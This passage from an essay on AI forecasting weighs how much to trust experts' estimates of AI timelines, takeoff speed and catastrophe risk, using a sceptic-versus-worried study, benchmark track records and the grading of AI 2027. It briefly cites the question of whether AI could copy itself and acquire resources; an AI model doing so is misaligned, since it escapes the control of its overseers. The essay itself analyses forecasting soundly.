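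The institute then had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical work together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. They read each other's arguments and proposed questions whose answers would change their minds. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction by 2100 was still about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. The best question they found about events before 2030 was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and acquire resources. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

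Much of that disagreement was about speed. When the institute asked about the next thousand years instead, the sceptics put the probability of AI causing extinction or a severe loss of human wellbeing at roughly 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at roughly 40 per cent. The sceptics generally expected powerful AI to take much longer to develop and the world to adjust gradually as it arrived.

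This result fits poorly with the equal weight view, which implies that the participants either were wrong to stay so far apart or didn't consider each other peers. Stubbornness may explain some of the disagreement. But people who disagree about how often the world changes abruptly, and how far to trust a chain of argument, can read the same essays without changing their minds. These are differences in priors, and facts that emerge by 2030 are unlikely to remove them.

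### Can track records set the weights?

A reader could give more weight to experts who have been right before. The most useful recent comparison is Todd's scoring of AI forecasts. He took part in LEAP, a panel through which the Forecasting Research Institute collects AI predictions from experts, superforecasters and the public.

Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI had already reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On a competitive programming test, he predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, also above the panel's average, and AI had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. A survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems.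 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

No method of averaging helps when nearly all the experts err in the same direction. Any average of the panel's FrontierMath forecasts would have been far too low. To do better, a reader would have had to forecast higher than the whole group, which requires some reason to think that all its members share a mistake.

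But Todd also found that most forecasters, including him, had been right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Christiano's test concerns GDP. The people who underestimated AI's abilities on benchmarks didn't underestimate its effect on the economy, so their poor record on benchmarks is weak evidence about their economic forecasts.

The misses are also fewer than they appear, because Todd traces many of them to one uncertainty. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, which settled many questions at once. If ten benchmark questions all depended on that outcome, and one forecaster had given it an 80 per cent chance and another 40 per cent, the results would favour the first forecaster by a ratio of 2. Treating the questions as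 independent would raise that ratio to 1,024.

Short-range results from the 2022 tournament support the same conclusion. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the questions settled by mid-2025, it found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, although superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more. It found no clear link between a person's accuracy on those questions and their estimate of extinction risk by 2100. Ranking participants by short-range accuracy would therefore not have shown which long-range estimate to trust.

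Kokotajlo's record is unusually easy to check because he publishes detailed scenarios. Williams notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. This is impressive, but readers remember the scenario partly because it held up. If 100 people had written such scenarios and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking prescient by luck, about five would look prescient.

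*AI 2027* is a better test because it was famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July they thought 75 per cent was a more accurate figure, and by August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70–90 per cent. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

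The grade depends on which predictions it includes and how they are measured and averaged. The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on a standard coding test by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5. It predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the company reached about $20 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 104 or 66 per cent of the expected pace, depending on whether an error in the group's original graph is corrected. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raised the overall figure from about 65 to 75 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own work, although they published their calculations.

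None of the graded predictions was about takeoff speed. *AI 2027* places the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, so progress in 2025 can't show whether the scenario is right about that step. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the step was about one year and Lifland's was about two, even though they had written the scenario together and shared its track record.

Kokotajlo's forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median date for AI replacing a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027. He was responding to evidence, as he should, but a reader who relies on him needs to know when the forecast she is using was made. Erdil's forecasts have also moved toward earlier dates. In 2025 he expected AI to be able to do everything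 a remote worker does by about 2045, and he thought AI was still very far from playing an unfamiliar video game from the online shop Steam. He now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027.

Success on short-range questions may not carry over to takeoff. From 2024 to 2026, a forecaster could do well on benchmark questions by assuming that recent trends would continue, without any special insight into when they would change. Takeoff speed depends on what happens to those trends once AI does the research, and on whether that changes the economy before or after it produces superintelligence.

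A reader can still give some weight to a forecaster's record. Suppose, for illustration, that past forecasts favour Kokotajlo over Erdil by 4 to 1. With probabilities of 60 per cent for Kokotajlo and 15 per cent for Erdil, equal weights give an average of 38, and weights of 4 to 1 give 51. If the reader sees only a one-in-four chance that skill at short-range questions carries over to takeoff, her average rises only from 38 to 41.

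Some forecasts that will soon be settled bear on takeoff more directly than benchmarks do. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Suppose he means 55 per cent and Erdil would say 10. If it happens, that favours Kokotajlo by 5.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, that favours Erdil by 2 to 1. Full automation would also start the first test of how fast research can go when labour is plentiful but computing power isn't.
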